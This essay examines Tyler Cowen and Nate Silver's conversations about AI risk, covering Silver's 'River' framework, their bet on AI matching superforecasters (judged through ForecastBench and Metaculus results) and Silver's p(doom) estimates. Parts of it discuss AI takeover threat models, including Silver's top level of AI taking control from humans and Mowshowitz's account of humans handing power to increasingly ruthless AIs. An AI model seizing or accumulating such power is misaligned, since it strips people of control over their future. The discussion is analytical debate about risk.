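# Tyler Cowen and Nate Silver on AI doom, p(doom) and "the River"

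## What is "the River", and do the people who fear AI belong in it?

Nate Silver is an American statistician and poker player who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and now writes the newsletter Silver Bulletin. Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution and hosts the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. In July 2024 Cowen interviewed Silver for the episode *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players*, ahead of the August publication of Silver's book *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything*. Silver spent three years on the book and conducted some 200 interviews for it. It begins with casinos, moves on to Silicon Valley and the fall of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and ends with the question of whether artificial intelligence could destroy humanity.

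An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though people define "doom" differently. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified them in his research, and Cowen and Silver have an ongoing dispute over how soon AI will match them.

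### The River and the Village

"The River" is Silver's name for a loose community of analytical, competitive risk-takers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes the definitions in Silver's book at length. Silver sorts the community's traits into two clusters. The cognitive cluster consists of abstract and analytical reasoning, a taste for building models, and "decoupling", the habit of judging a question apart from its context. The personality cluster consists of competitiveness, a critical and independent mind, and tolerance for risk. Silver says these traits are found among poker professionals, sports bettors, hedge-fund traders, venture capitalists, startup founders and crypto investors. He calls the community "my tribe".

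The River's rival is the Village, which consists of people in government, much of the media and parts of academia, and has left-of-centre politics. Silver excludes some of the more quantitative academic fields, such as economics. He says that people in the Village are driven by group loyalty and think Riverians are naive about politics, while Riverians see taking a party's side as a way to avoid analysis.

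The two differ most sharply over expected value, the average of a choice's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *The Bookmaker* (2024), a hostile review in *The Point*, illustrates this with the 2016 US election. Silver put Donald Trump's chances at 29 percent, while the Huffington Post's forecast was about 2 percent. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $500 if Trump wins and costs $100 if he loses. At 2 percent the bet is worth 0.02 × 500 − 0.98 × 100, an average loss of $88. At 29 percent it is worth 0.29 × 500 − 0.71 × 100, an average gain of $74. After Trump won, many readers were furious with Silver for making Hillary Clinton the favourite. Others thanked him for a profitable bet, and he came to treat this difference in reaction as a test of who belonged to the River.

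Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good, and it is a major funder of work on AI risk. The rationalists are an overlapping community, based in the Bay Area and on online forums, who are devoted to reasoning well and have long worried about AI. Silver places both groups "further upstream", where people apply gamblers' tools to large, general questions rather than to bets for money. He told Rob Wiblin, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that effective altruists share the poker player's urge to put numbers on things that are hard to measure. Unlike a poker player who estimates badly, though, a philosopher who misjudges the value of the far future doesn't go broke.

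### Bankman-Fried's coin

Bankman-Fried founded the crypto exchange FTX and became one of EA's largest donors. FTX collapsed in 2022, and he later received a 25-year sentence for fraud. In January 2022, before the collapse, Cowen asked him in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* whether he would play a hypothetical game, and keep playing, double or nothing. The game has a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 percent chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two worlds never interact, so that the second adds a full Earth's worth of value. He accepted the terms and did not object when Cowen inferred that he would keep playing. Cowen suggested that this led to "nonexistence" by way of the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin game whose expected payoff is infinite but which no sensible person would pay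 much to enter. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Silver retells the story with a fair coin that makes the world 2.00001 times as good on heads and destroys it on tails. If the present world is worth V, one flip has an expected value of ½ × 2.00001V + ½ × 0, or 1.000005V, which is slightly more than V. A strict maximiser of expected value would therefore flip, and would flip again after every win because the same calculation applies. The world's chance of surviving ten flips is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A surviving world would be worth about 1,024.05V, so the expected value of ten flips is about 1.00005V, all of it from that one case in 1,024. Cowen's version gives a 51 percent chance of winning each round, which raises the chance of surviving ten rounds only to about 1 in 840.

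Professional gamblers handle a small version of this problem every day. Silver told Wiblin that the rational aim is to maximise returns while keeping the risk of ruin very low, and he alluded to the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. For a double-or-nothing bet at 51 percent, the formula gives 51 − 49, or 2 percent of the bankroll. For Silver's fair coin, it gives about one part in 200,000. Nobody can stake just a fraction of the planet, so a Kelly bettor would refuse Silver's bet.

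*Flipping Out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the flip by arguing that intuition misjudges the prize. Doubling everything of value would take far more than a second Earth, because the prize has to match the value of everyone alive and everything humanity might yet become. After a few wins the world would be close to perfect, no further offer could tempt anyone, and the flipping would stop. That is a fair defence of flipping once or twice, but it depends on a ceiling on value, and Bankman-Fried had told Cowen that he felt "very strongly" that one should be risk-neutral about social welfare. A commenter on the post adds that the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas studied a similar game with a coin weighted 99.9 percent towards heads, and found that always accepting and sometimes refusing both have implausible consequences. The commenter takes the lack of an agreed solution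 as a reason not to bet the universe on either view.

Silver spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times, before, during and after the bankruptcy, and found him consistent in his view that anyone who did not risk ruin was not maximising hard enough. Wiblin had assumed that Bankman-Fried's talk of the coin flip was only theoretical. Silver also thinks Bankman-Fried was bad at the maximising he advocated, and estimates that his insistence on testifying at his trial added 10 or 15 years to his sentence. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as willing to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen reposted the remark under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

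Silver likes the River, but he is uneasy that the same style of reasoning is common among people who run AI companies. He interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in mid-2022. Silver told Wiblin that Altman accepted that misaligned AI could be catastrophic for civilisation, but thought the risk worth taking because he expected AI to end global poverty and lengthen lives. Silver doubts that Altman would take the gamble at 50/50 odds, but one of Silver's sources thought he might at 90/10. If a gamble with a 10% chance of ruin is taken seven times, ruin is more likely than not.

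Wiblin pointed out that Bankman-Fried hid his gamble from depositors who stood to gain nothing from it, whereas Altman has said openly that AI could kill everyone, and everyone stands to benefit if it goes well. Silver agreed, and added that Altman's candour made him more trustworthy. These are good reasons to think better of Altman's character, and openness does give governments a chance to step in. But the risk of ruin is just as large, and most of the people exposed to it never agreed to the bet. The Daily Economy's *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating* argues that the gambling half of Silver's book has little to do with the AI half, since a poker professional makes constrained moves in order to keep playing and never stakes everything. That criticism of the book's structure has some merit, but the same contrast also describes the danger, which is that people used to survivable losses bring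 their gambling habits to AI, where the losses may not be survivable.

### "Epistemic defects" and the Bay Area bubble

In the 2024 episode, Cowen questioned whether all these people belong together. "Those are very different groups, though," he said, and he asked whether some of them get fooled more than others. He exempted hedge funds, which "face very strict discipline", but found effective altruists and rationalists "a bit clueless". He mostly likes EA, but regularly sees "some epistemic defect" in its people. Silver mostly likes them too, but said they are too trusting. He said poker players develop good "BS detectors" because they have seen many clever young men go on a winning streak and turn out to be frauds, and he thinks effective altruists may lack them. He also called effective altruists less competitive than the rest of the River, which left the movement open to capture by someone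 as competitive as Bankman-Fried.

In his interview with Wiblin, Silver says that without money or a career at stake, effective altruists learn less about the limits of their models, and a back-of-the-envelope figure can become a commitment. He also draws on game theory. He dislikes the philosopher Peter Singer's strict impartiality, which counts a stranger's welfare as much as a friend's, partly because he expects a group that won't defend its own interests to be exploited sooner or later. He leans towards rule utilitarianism, which asks what would follow if everyone adopted a given rule. He would also break EA into several competing organisations, and he worries about groupthink in work on AI risk, where he would like to see more outsiders, including religious believers.

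Even so, Silver could name no group that gives better advice on doing good than effective altruists, and he thought he would probably spend more on AI risk than they do now. Peter McCluskey, an investor, replies in a review on his own site (Bayesian Investor's *On the Edge* (2024)) that Silver makes the movement sound more utilitarian than it is. He says strict utilitarians helped to start it, but people with more mixed views have made most of the funding decisions.

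A year later, in *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025), Silver named Mowshowitz as his guide to AI news and called him "very levelheaded". Cowen, amused by the word, replied, "But he thinks it's going to kill us all." Silver then conceded that the AI-safety and rationalist community "is a bubble". His example was Manifest, a conference in Berkeley for prediction-market enthusiasts, where he found people weird and proud of it. He said that makes them open-minded, but they may underrate political constraints and people's ability to adapt. He also thought EA's reputation should have suffered more over Bankman-Fried than it did.

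Cowen then said he thinks belief in doom goes together with polyamory, and asked why. Silver suggested an economic reason, that people who expect the world to end may as well enjoy themselves. Cowen found this "too economistic" and suspected that some people are psychologically predisposed to both. Silver also suggested that the group doesn't feel very bound by convention and is detached enough to act on its ideas.

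Neither man offered data for the correlation. If it is real, it could affect how much weight to give to the number of clever people who are worried. If one temperament draws people to the same parties, blogs and conclusion, a thousand believers from that scene are weaker evidence than a thousand who reached the conclusion separately, and an outsider who had been deferring to them should defer somewhat less. But the correlation cannot show that the conclusion is false. People unusually open to strange ideas will accept more bad ones and will also be early to the occasional one that turns out to be right, so the arguments about AI have to be checked on their own merits.

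The charge that effective altruists are gullible has a similar limit. They misjudged a man, and spotting bluffs in poker is also a skill of judging people. Players develop it over thousands of hands with quick results. Nobody can practice forecasting human extinction that way, so everyone who estimates p(doom), including those who put it near zero, lacks the discipline Cowen admires in hedge funds.

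### How well the category holds up

Reviews of the book were mixed. ABC News' *Nate Silver makes a compelling case for taking more risks* was warm, and Michael Rosen, in the Washington Examiner, thought the theme of risk held the stories together. National Review's *Nate Silver’s Latest Doesn’t Glitter* (2024) found no unifying theme. Reviewers argued most about the division into River and Village. The Point observes that it leaves out schoolteachers and farmers, and that progressive bloggers were already using "the Village" as an insult in the 2000s. Its deeper objection is that the people who reliably win are casino owners, who take hardly any risk. Mowshowitz is convinced that the River exists, but he adds a third camp, "the Wilderness", for Trump and the Village's other natural enemies. Leaving groups out matters less if Silver meant only to describe two elites, as The Daily Economy reads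 him.

Silver claims there is a "scientific consensus" behind the fears about AI, but The Point denies it. McCluskey, a friendly reader, also thinks "consensus" may be too strong a word, though he finds experts far more worried about AI than they were about any earlier invention.

Richard Hanania's *The Village and the River* (2024) contrasts conformists who are at least somewhat responsible with risk-takers who are more likely to do great things "or destroy the world". The reviewer for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* sees a single spectrum, with degenerate gamblers at the bottom and utilitarian philosophers and tech founders at the top. He values the book mainly as a guide to how such people think.

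As a way of thinking, the River includes the people who fear AI. They reason in probabilities and weigh small chances of enormous losses, as Altman does when he decides to go ahead. Some of them fit the rest of the profile too. Mowshowitz bet on sports for a living until Congress made that much harder, and later worked at the trading firm Jane Street, so he has had plenty of the exposure to bluffing and hard feedback that Silver looks for. The appetite for risk fits them least well. McCluskey writes that the book mostly describes his own tribe, but he would put less emphasis on that trait. He tolerates the stock market because it has made him more secure, and he is preparing for high-risk decisions about AI because he sees no way to avoid them.

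## What did Cowen and Silver say to each other about AI, and whose forecasts have held up?

Cowen and Silver discussed p(doom) only in passing in the episode they recorded on 22 July 2024. Silver said his book gives reasons for optimism and pessimism about it, and checked that Cowen's audience would know the term. Cowen joked that anyone who didn't know it deserved doom. Neither man gave a number. They disagreed about how capable AI would become, and how soon.

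### The 2024 exchange

Cowen started by asking when AI would put Silver out of work. He imagined a program that interviews Silver for half an hour about the next presidential election, pays him a small fee and makes the forecast without him. Silver thought election forecasting might be one of the safer jobs, because the mathematics is fairly complex, the data are sparse and the forecaster often has to make judgement calls. He also doubted that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, was inevitable. He thought AI might level off at the ability of a very smart human generalist and be stronger in some areas. He had grown less sure of superintelligence in the six months since his book went to the printer.

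Cowen then set a lower bar, an AI as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters. He guessed that this would take three to four years: "Closer to three, maybe even two." Silver said he would take "the over", meaning he would bet on it taking longer. Cowen asked whether that meant five years or 200, and Silver said 15 or 20.

Silver was fascinated by large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But he thought it plausible that they reveal more about the mathematical structure of language than about the intelligence of AI. If so, a model could write fluently because language is full of regularities, and still be poor at predicting events.

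Cowen replied that AI could already do problems from the Math Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and that someone working on this had forecast that AI would win Olympiads within a year. He said the forecast could be wrong, but he took it seriously because the date was close. Silver didn't dispute the forecast, but said that prediction is a hard skill and that life experience probably helps. He was sure AI already beat people at structured tasks, such as estimating from millions of records who will respond to a spam email, but he expected it to struggle with less structured ones.

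### The rematch

They met again on 23 July 2025, just after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Cowen claimed to have predicted this, though in 2024 he had passed on someone else's prediction. "Gold" is also a lower bar than "win", since dozens of students earn gold each year. Even so, it was a good forecast. Cowen pointed out that a year earlier, models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry".

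Cowen's memory of the superforecaster bet was also slightly off. He recalled Silver saying "at least 10 to 15 years" and himself saying two to three. Silver did not correct him and called the range "probably about right". He said the past year's AI progress had been slightly slower than his middle guess, at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected. Cowen now said one to two years and called it the same prediction as before. The table gives the figures from the recordings, with the dates they imply.

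| Recorded | Cowen's guess | Date implied | Silver's guess | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 3–4 years, "maybe even two" | mid-2027 to mid-2028, perhaps mid-2026 | 15 or 20 years | 2039 to 2044 |
| July 2025 | 1–2 years | mid-2026 to mid-2027 | about 10–15 years | 2035 to 2040 |

Cowen's date moved about a year earlier, and Silver's about four years earlier. Silver's shift is odd because he finds progress a little slow, which should have made his date later. He probably just accepted Cowen's figure, so the new range is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

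Silver gave several reasons for his doubts. He said a Math Olympiad problem is static, while the inputs to a forecast keep changing. He gave the example of poker, at which he said language models were "very, very bad". Specialised programs called solvers play it very well, but even a strong computer can take minutes over a hand that a human player judges in seconds. When he asked the models why they played badly, their answer was that they struggled to adapt quickly to opponents who were changing strategies.

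He also suspected some "teaching to the test", because developers aimed at the Olympiad for its prestige and some answers might be implicit in the training data. He alluded to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data can break down once people change their behaviour, and thought a version of it applied to AI.

Cowen saw nothing wrong with teaching to the test, since a test should cover what people think is important. When Silver said that language models were also bad at chess, Cowen replied that other AI models play it superbly. Silver agreed, but thought this raised the question of what it means to be generally intelligent. He expected developers to patch the gaps with "scaffolding of model on top of model".

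They also rated superforecasters differently. Cowen thought five of them could write a five-page prompt for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, and "we'd be there already". He saw superforecasters as disciplined people with good methods, not Einsteins. Silver doubted that a thought process transfers so easily. He said that studying the taste of his partner, an artist, would probably raise his own eye for art to a B+ at most, and that a B+ trader is often on the losing side in markets.

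Earlier in the conversation, Cowen had asked whether a technology company could predict elections better than anyone by feeding everyone's Facebook posts into a model. Silver doubted it. He said he could probably guess a person's vote with 90 percent accuracy from a name and a zip code, but a miss of a few points is a disaster in an election. Forecasters also know roughly how wrong polls tend to be because polling records go back to 1936, while AI models had no such record to calibrate against.

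### "It can do us all in"

Later in the episode, Silver said his p(doom) had risen since he wrote the book. Cowen remarked that Silver didn't think AI "can be a superforecaster, but it can do us all in". This was Cowen's strongest point in either conversation. To take over the world, an AI would have to anticipate how governments, companies and armies would respond. It is hard to see how it could do that if, as Silver had just argued, AI is weak where opponents adapt, as they do in poker.

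The objection rests on the assumptions that doom would come from AI outwitting people and that Silver's two predictions cover the same period. Silver challenged the first. He worried about people killing other people with AI that makes it easier to produce weapons or dangerous chemicals, or to carry out terrorism. AI could help kill a great many people this way even if it were a poor forecaster, because a human would supply the motive and the plan, and AI would only have to supply technical help. Silver could also have challenged the second assumption, since he expected AI to match superforecasters by about 2040 at the latest, and a p(doom) with no end date also covers everything that happens after that.

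Cowen answered that the misuses Silver listed would be "some bad events", not doom, and compared them to drones, which already do harm every day. He was right about most of them. A chemical attack, for example, could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity's survival. Silver's case for doom also requires that a small group could get a weapon capable of killing nearly everyone and that defences would fail to stop it. For this he cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that humanity may eventually invent a technology with which any one "crazy person" could destroy the world.

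Cowen's comparison with drones is not an adequate reply to Bostrom, because a drone damages only what it hits, whereas an engineered virus could keep spreading. The comparison works only if AI-assisted weapons stay limited in the way drones are, and Cowen gave no argument that they would. Silver didn't estimate how likely such a technology is or when it might arrive. He added the good news that AI systems had turned out more human-like than people expected.

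Although Cowen expected AI to match the best human forecasters within two years and Silver expected it to take a decade or more, Silver was the one who worried about doom, which Cowen dismissed. Cowen's views are consistent, because he thought an AI as good as a superforecaster would fall short of superintelligence, and his general case against doom estimates doesn't depend on AI being weak.

But the force of his objection depends on how hard forecasting is. If it takes only discipline and good methods, as Cowen thinks, then an AI that can't do it is weak and not very frightening. If forecasting is one of the hardest skills, as Silver thinks, an AI could lack it and still be dangerously good at chemistry or hacking.

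### How the superforecaster bet turned out

Few people published reactions to either exchange. New Savanna's *Nate Silver on AI and AI as superforcasters* (2025) reprints most of the second without comment. The substantial response came from the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger used the dispute to introduce new results and judged Cowen "closer to the mark".

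Their evidence was ForecastBench, a test that asks language models 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. The institute generates half of the questions automatically from data series, for example whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their average for the past year. The other half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Because nobody knows the answers yet, no model can have memorised them.

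ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70 percent to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. The institute also adjusts scores for question difficulty, so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

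In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Superforecasters' error was therefore 68 percent lower than that of a constant 50 percent guess, and GPT-4.5's was 60 percent lower. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Even the end of that interval was years before Silver's earliest date. A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and kept the November projection.

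These early results had weaknesses. The main leaderboard gave models the current market forecast on market questions, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to link them statistically through other models. The test was also harder on AI than Cowen's bet, which required only an AI as good as one superforecaster. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the institute's post noted that the test compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

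In spring 2026, superforecasters still beat the best AI by a wide margin on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported an error of roughly 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, about 50 percent larger. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its numbers came from the same benchmark. It also warned against trusting early rankings. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had fallen back below them by April.

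AI matched superforecasters on the automatically generated questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. Across both halves of the test, comparing Cassi with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41 percent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, so the data could not distinguish them from superforecasters either.

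The main objection to this result is the age of the human scores. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that the statistical comparison grows less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complains that the AI systems are being compared with people who "left the track two years ago". *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, raises a different problem. None of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August had clearly beaten the market price they received with the question, after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, which puts them at a similar level, but the market half of the test gives little proof that either had independent insight.

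Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human scores, because people and bots answer the same questions over the same period, and the bots can't see the people's answers. The people are ten "Pro" forecasters, who are not necessarily superforecasters in Tetlock's sense. From January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

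The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, just before the rematch. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small. On 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26 for the summer tournament, far too small a difference to show that the Pros were ahead.

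In the individual rankings, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. So at least one bot outscored the other six Pros, which comes close to the test Cowen set. But the quality of the bot matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Some forecasters changed their minds during the year. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He thought so partly because the models seemed bad at producing new insights, a reason he dropped once they began solving important open problems in mathematics. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in another contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that builds such bots. Scott Alexander (2026), who writes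 the blog Astral Codex Ten, went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

Cowen has won this bet. AI reached approximate parity in July 2026, at the early end of the range he gave in 2025 and a year sooner than his main guess in 2024. The best humans may still have a slight advantage, but even then Silver's forecast of 2035 or later would be wrong. He expected changing, unstructured questions to hold AI back for a decade or more, but the gap on such questions closed in about a year.

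Silver was closer to right about the method. Nobody seems to have tried Cowen's five-page prompt in the form he described, but Metaculus enters its own bots, which combine a news search with a short standard prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as a professional forecaster and give extra weight to the status quo. The best of these bots used GPT-5.1 and finished outside the top ten in the spring. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. This is close to the "scaffolding of model on top of model" that Silver expected. According to Alexander, ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so the scaffolding may soon matter less.

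Silver's point about B+ traders is harder to judge. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of one forecasting start-up told him about an AI that had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. Alexander believes the founder, but founders are more likely to talk about their bots when they win, and Dominus's finding about market prices also suggests caution. Cowen's original question of when an AI could take over Silver's presidential forecast can't be answered yet, because the next presidential election is in 2028. It is also unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges.

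By winning the bet, Cowen weakened his own objection to fears of AI doom. In 2025 he could ask how an AI that couldn't match a superforecaster was supposed to destroy humanity. Now that AI roughly can, anyone who expects no catastrophe needs a different reason. The result removes one of the limits on AI that made Silver's fear look inconsistent, but it doesn't show that doom is likely, because being good at forecasting doesn't make an AI hostile or give it weapons or control of anything.

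## How likely does Silver think an AI catastrophe is?

In January 2025 Silver wrote in his newsletter that his p(doom) was "well in line with the expert consensus", which he put at 5 to 10 percent. He counted both dystopia and destruction as doom, so his estimate for extinction alone would have to be lower. Earlier, when Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, said that Silver put the risk of doom from AI at about 2 to 20 percent, Silver didn't correct him.

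Any estimate of p(doom) combines a guess about how far AI will go with a guess about how badly things would turn out if it went that far. Silver's book has a scale for the first guess and a chart for the second.

### The Technological Richter Scale

The Technological Richter Scale rates how much an invention changes the world, from 1 to 10. Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* reproduces the book's account of it. Like the earthquake scale Silver borrows from, it is logarithmic, and he treats each whole point as ten times as much power. For earthquakes, a point means ten times the ground motion but about 32 times the energy. Bigger events are also rarer on both scales, so 6s occur about ten times as often as 7s.

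Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 2 is something only your family knows about, such as a better way to brine a chicken. Level 4 is an invention that somebody pays for. Cool Ranch Doritos are a 5, Post-it notes are a 6.0, and the video recorder is a 6.8 or 6.9. The argument about AI concerns the levels above that.

| Level | What it takes | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
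| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disrupting the whole of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humans' dominant position, or another form of "technological singularity" |

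Silver admits that nuclear weapons are an odd case, because people in a country with a nuclear umbrella rarely notice them. He rates them a 9 on expected value, since they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity.

The ratings are rough. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Mowshowitz polled his followers on how it compared with various 6s, and it lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. The scale is logarithmic, so a one-point disagreement is a factor of ten.

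The rule about rarity gives a rough base rate. Silver says you can count the 9s on one or two hands. If 10s are ten times rarer, all of human history should contain at most one. That is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before calling any particular invention a 10. But people who expect AI to be a 10 have a specific reason, which is that a sufficiently capable AI could take over the work of inventing.

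Silver's chart shows how good or bad the outcome would be at each level AI might reach. At level 10, the chances are split evenly between very good and very bad outcomes. The bad half may be partly due to how he defines level 10, since his leading example is AI taking control from humans. Someone who imagines powerful AI that cures diseases and stays under human control might call it a 9, which would make level 10 look more dangerous.

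### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz thinks the chart is too pessimistic at the lower levels and not pessimistic enough at the top. If AI stopped at level 8, he would give at least a 70 percent chance of an extraordinarily good result. If it stopped at level 7, he would give at least a 90 percent chance of a substantially good one. He finds the distribution at level 9 reasonable but has trouble imagining an AI that reaches 9 and doesn't soon reach 10.

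At level 10, Mowshowitz says the odds are "definitely against us". His argument applies even if developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. People, companies and countries would still compete, and those that let their AIs make the decisions would beat those that didn't. Humans would hand over more and more to increasingly ruthless AIs, until humans could no longer earn a living in the market or hold on to power. Preventing this would take a collective agreement to protect humans as the less capable party, which Mowshowitz thinks would be very hard to reach. He adds that nobody should assume developers will solve alignment.

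This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks obedient AI would be enough. It is weaker as a forecast, because it depends on governments failing to limit the handover, and governments do sometimes restrain competition that hurts everyone. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is still "drawing live", a poker term for a losing hand that the next card could save. Much of his hope comes from the possibility that his own model is wrong.

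He also complains that most optimists never reach this argument. He lists more than 30 common reasons for thinking AI won't be transformative, including that AI can only recombine its training data, that intelligence matters little without a body, and that humanity would never be so stupid as to build it. The one he takes most seriously is that AI progress follows an S-curve and is already near the top. These are all reasons to expect an 8, but they don't show that a 10 would go well. He would like these optimists to say that they expect about an 8.0 but would be very worried by anything above 9, so that the debate could focus on what they actually dispute. A commenter added another reason, that transformative AI will come only after everyone now alive is dead.

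Mowshowitz grants that there are respectable arguments about level 10 itself, mainly that alignment may be easier than he thinks. But his complaint applies to a good deal of optimism about AI, including some of Silver's.

### Working back from 5 to 10 percent

The scale and the chart make it possible to see what Silver's number implies. The total risk is the chance of reaching each level multiplied by the chance of doom at that level, added up. Suppose, for illustration, that all the risk lies at level 10. Then

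p(doom) = P(level 10) × P(doom at level 10).

With Silver's even split, a p(doom) of 5 to 10 percent implies a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI reaches level 10. The table shows how p(doom) changes with the two guesses. Mowshowitz thinks the odds are much worse than even but gives no figure in his reply, so the table uses 80 percent as a stand-in.

| Chance of reaching level 10 | Chance of doom there | p(doom) |
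|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |

Some risk could also come from level 9. If AI had a 30 percent chance of stopping there and 5 percent of those futures ended in doom, level 9 would account for 1.5 percentage points of the total risk, and the implied chance of reaching level 10 would fall to between 7 and 17 percent.

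On these figures, Silver's reassurance comes mostly from doubting that AI will reach a 10, which he doesn't think would be safe. His p(doom) should therefore rise as AI improves, even if nobody learns anything new about whether AI can be controlled.

In September 2025, Silver gave numbers for the first guess in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He put a 25 percent chance on AI that "just blows our socks off" fairly soon, and another 25 percent on the same thing happening over one to three decades. He put the remaining 50 percent on AI that matters more than the internet or the car but doesn't fundamentally change how people deal with each other. That last outcome would be between 8 and 9 on his own scale.

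If "blows our socks off" means level 10, the even split gives a p(doom) of 25 percent, far above the figure from January. But the phrase could also cover many 9s, so Silver hadn't necessarily tripled his estimate. A p(doom) of 5 to 10 percent fits his later forecast only if most of the futures that would astonish him fall short of a 10, or if he had come to think a 10 less dangerous.

### The expert consensus

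Silver's estimate of 5 to 10 percent matches the largest survey of AI researchers from the years before he wrote. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions of the question and 10 percent for the third.

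The 10 percent median came from a question about only those catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. A catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so the higher median shows how much the wording affected the answers. The averages were higher than the medians, at about 14 to 19 percent, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The 5 to 10 percent figure is the middle of widely scattered opinions, which supports the reviewers who objected to Silver's talk of consensus.

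In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3 percent. Silver told Cowen that superforecasters' skill would be hard for AI to match, yet his own view of doom is much closer to the researchers'. Some of the gap between him and the superforecasters comes from definitions, because the tournament's question left out dystopia and anything after 2100. But the superforecasters gave only about a 2 percent chance even to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

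These answers date from 2022 and 2023. Silver said in January 2025 that he was in line with the experts, but they had given these answers before much of the recent progress.

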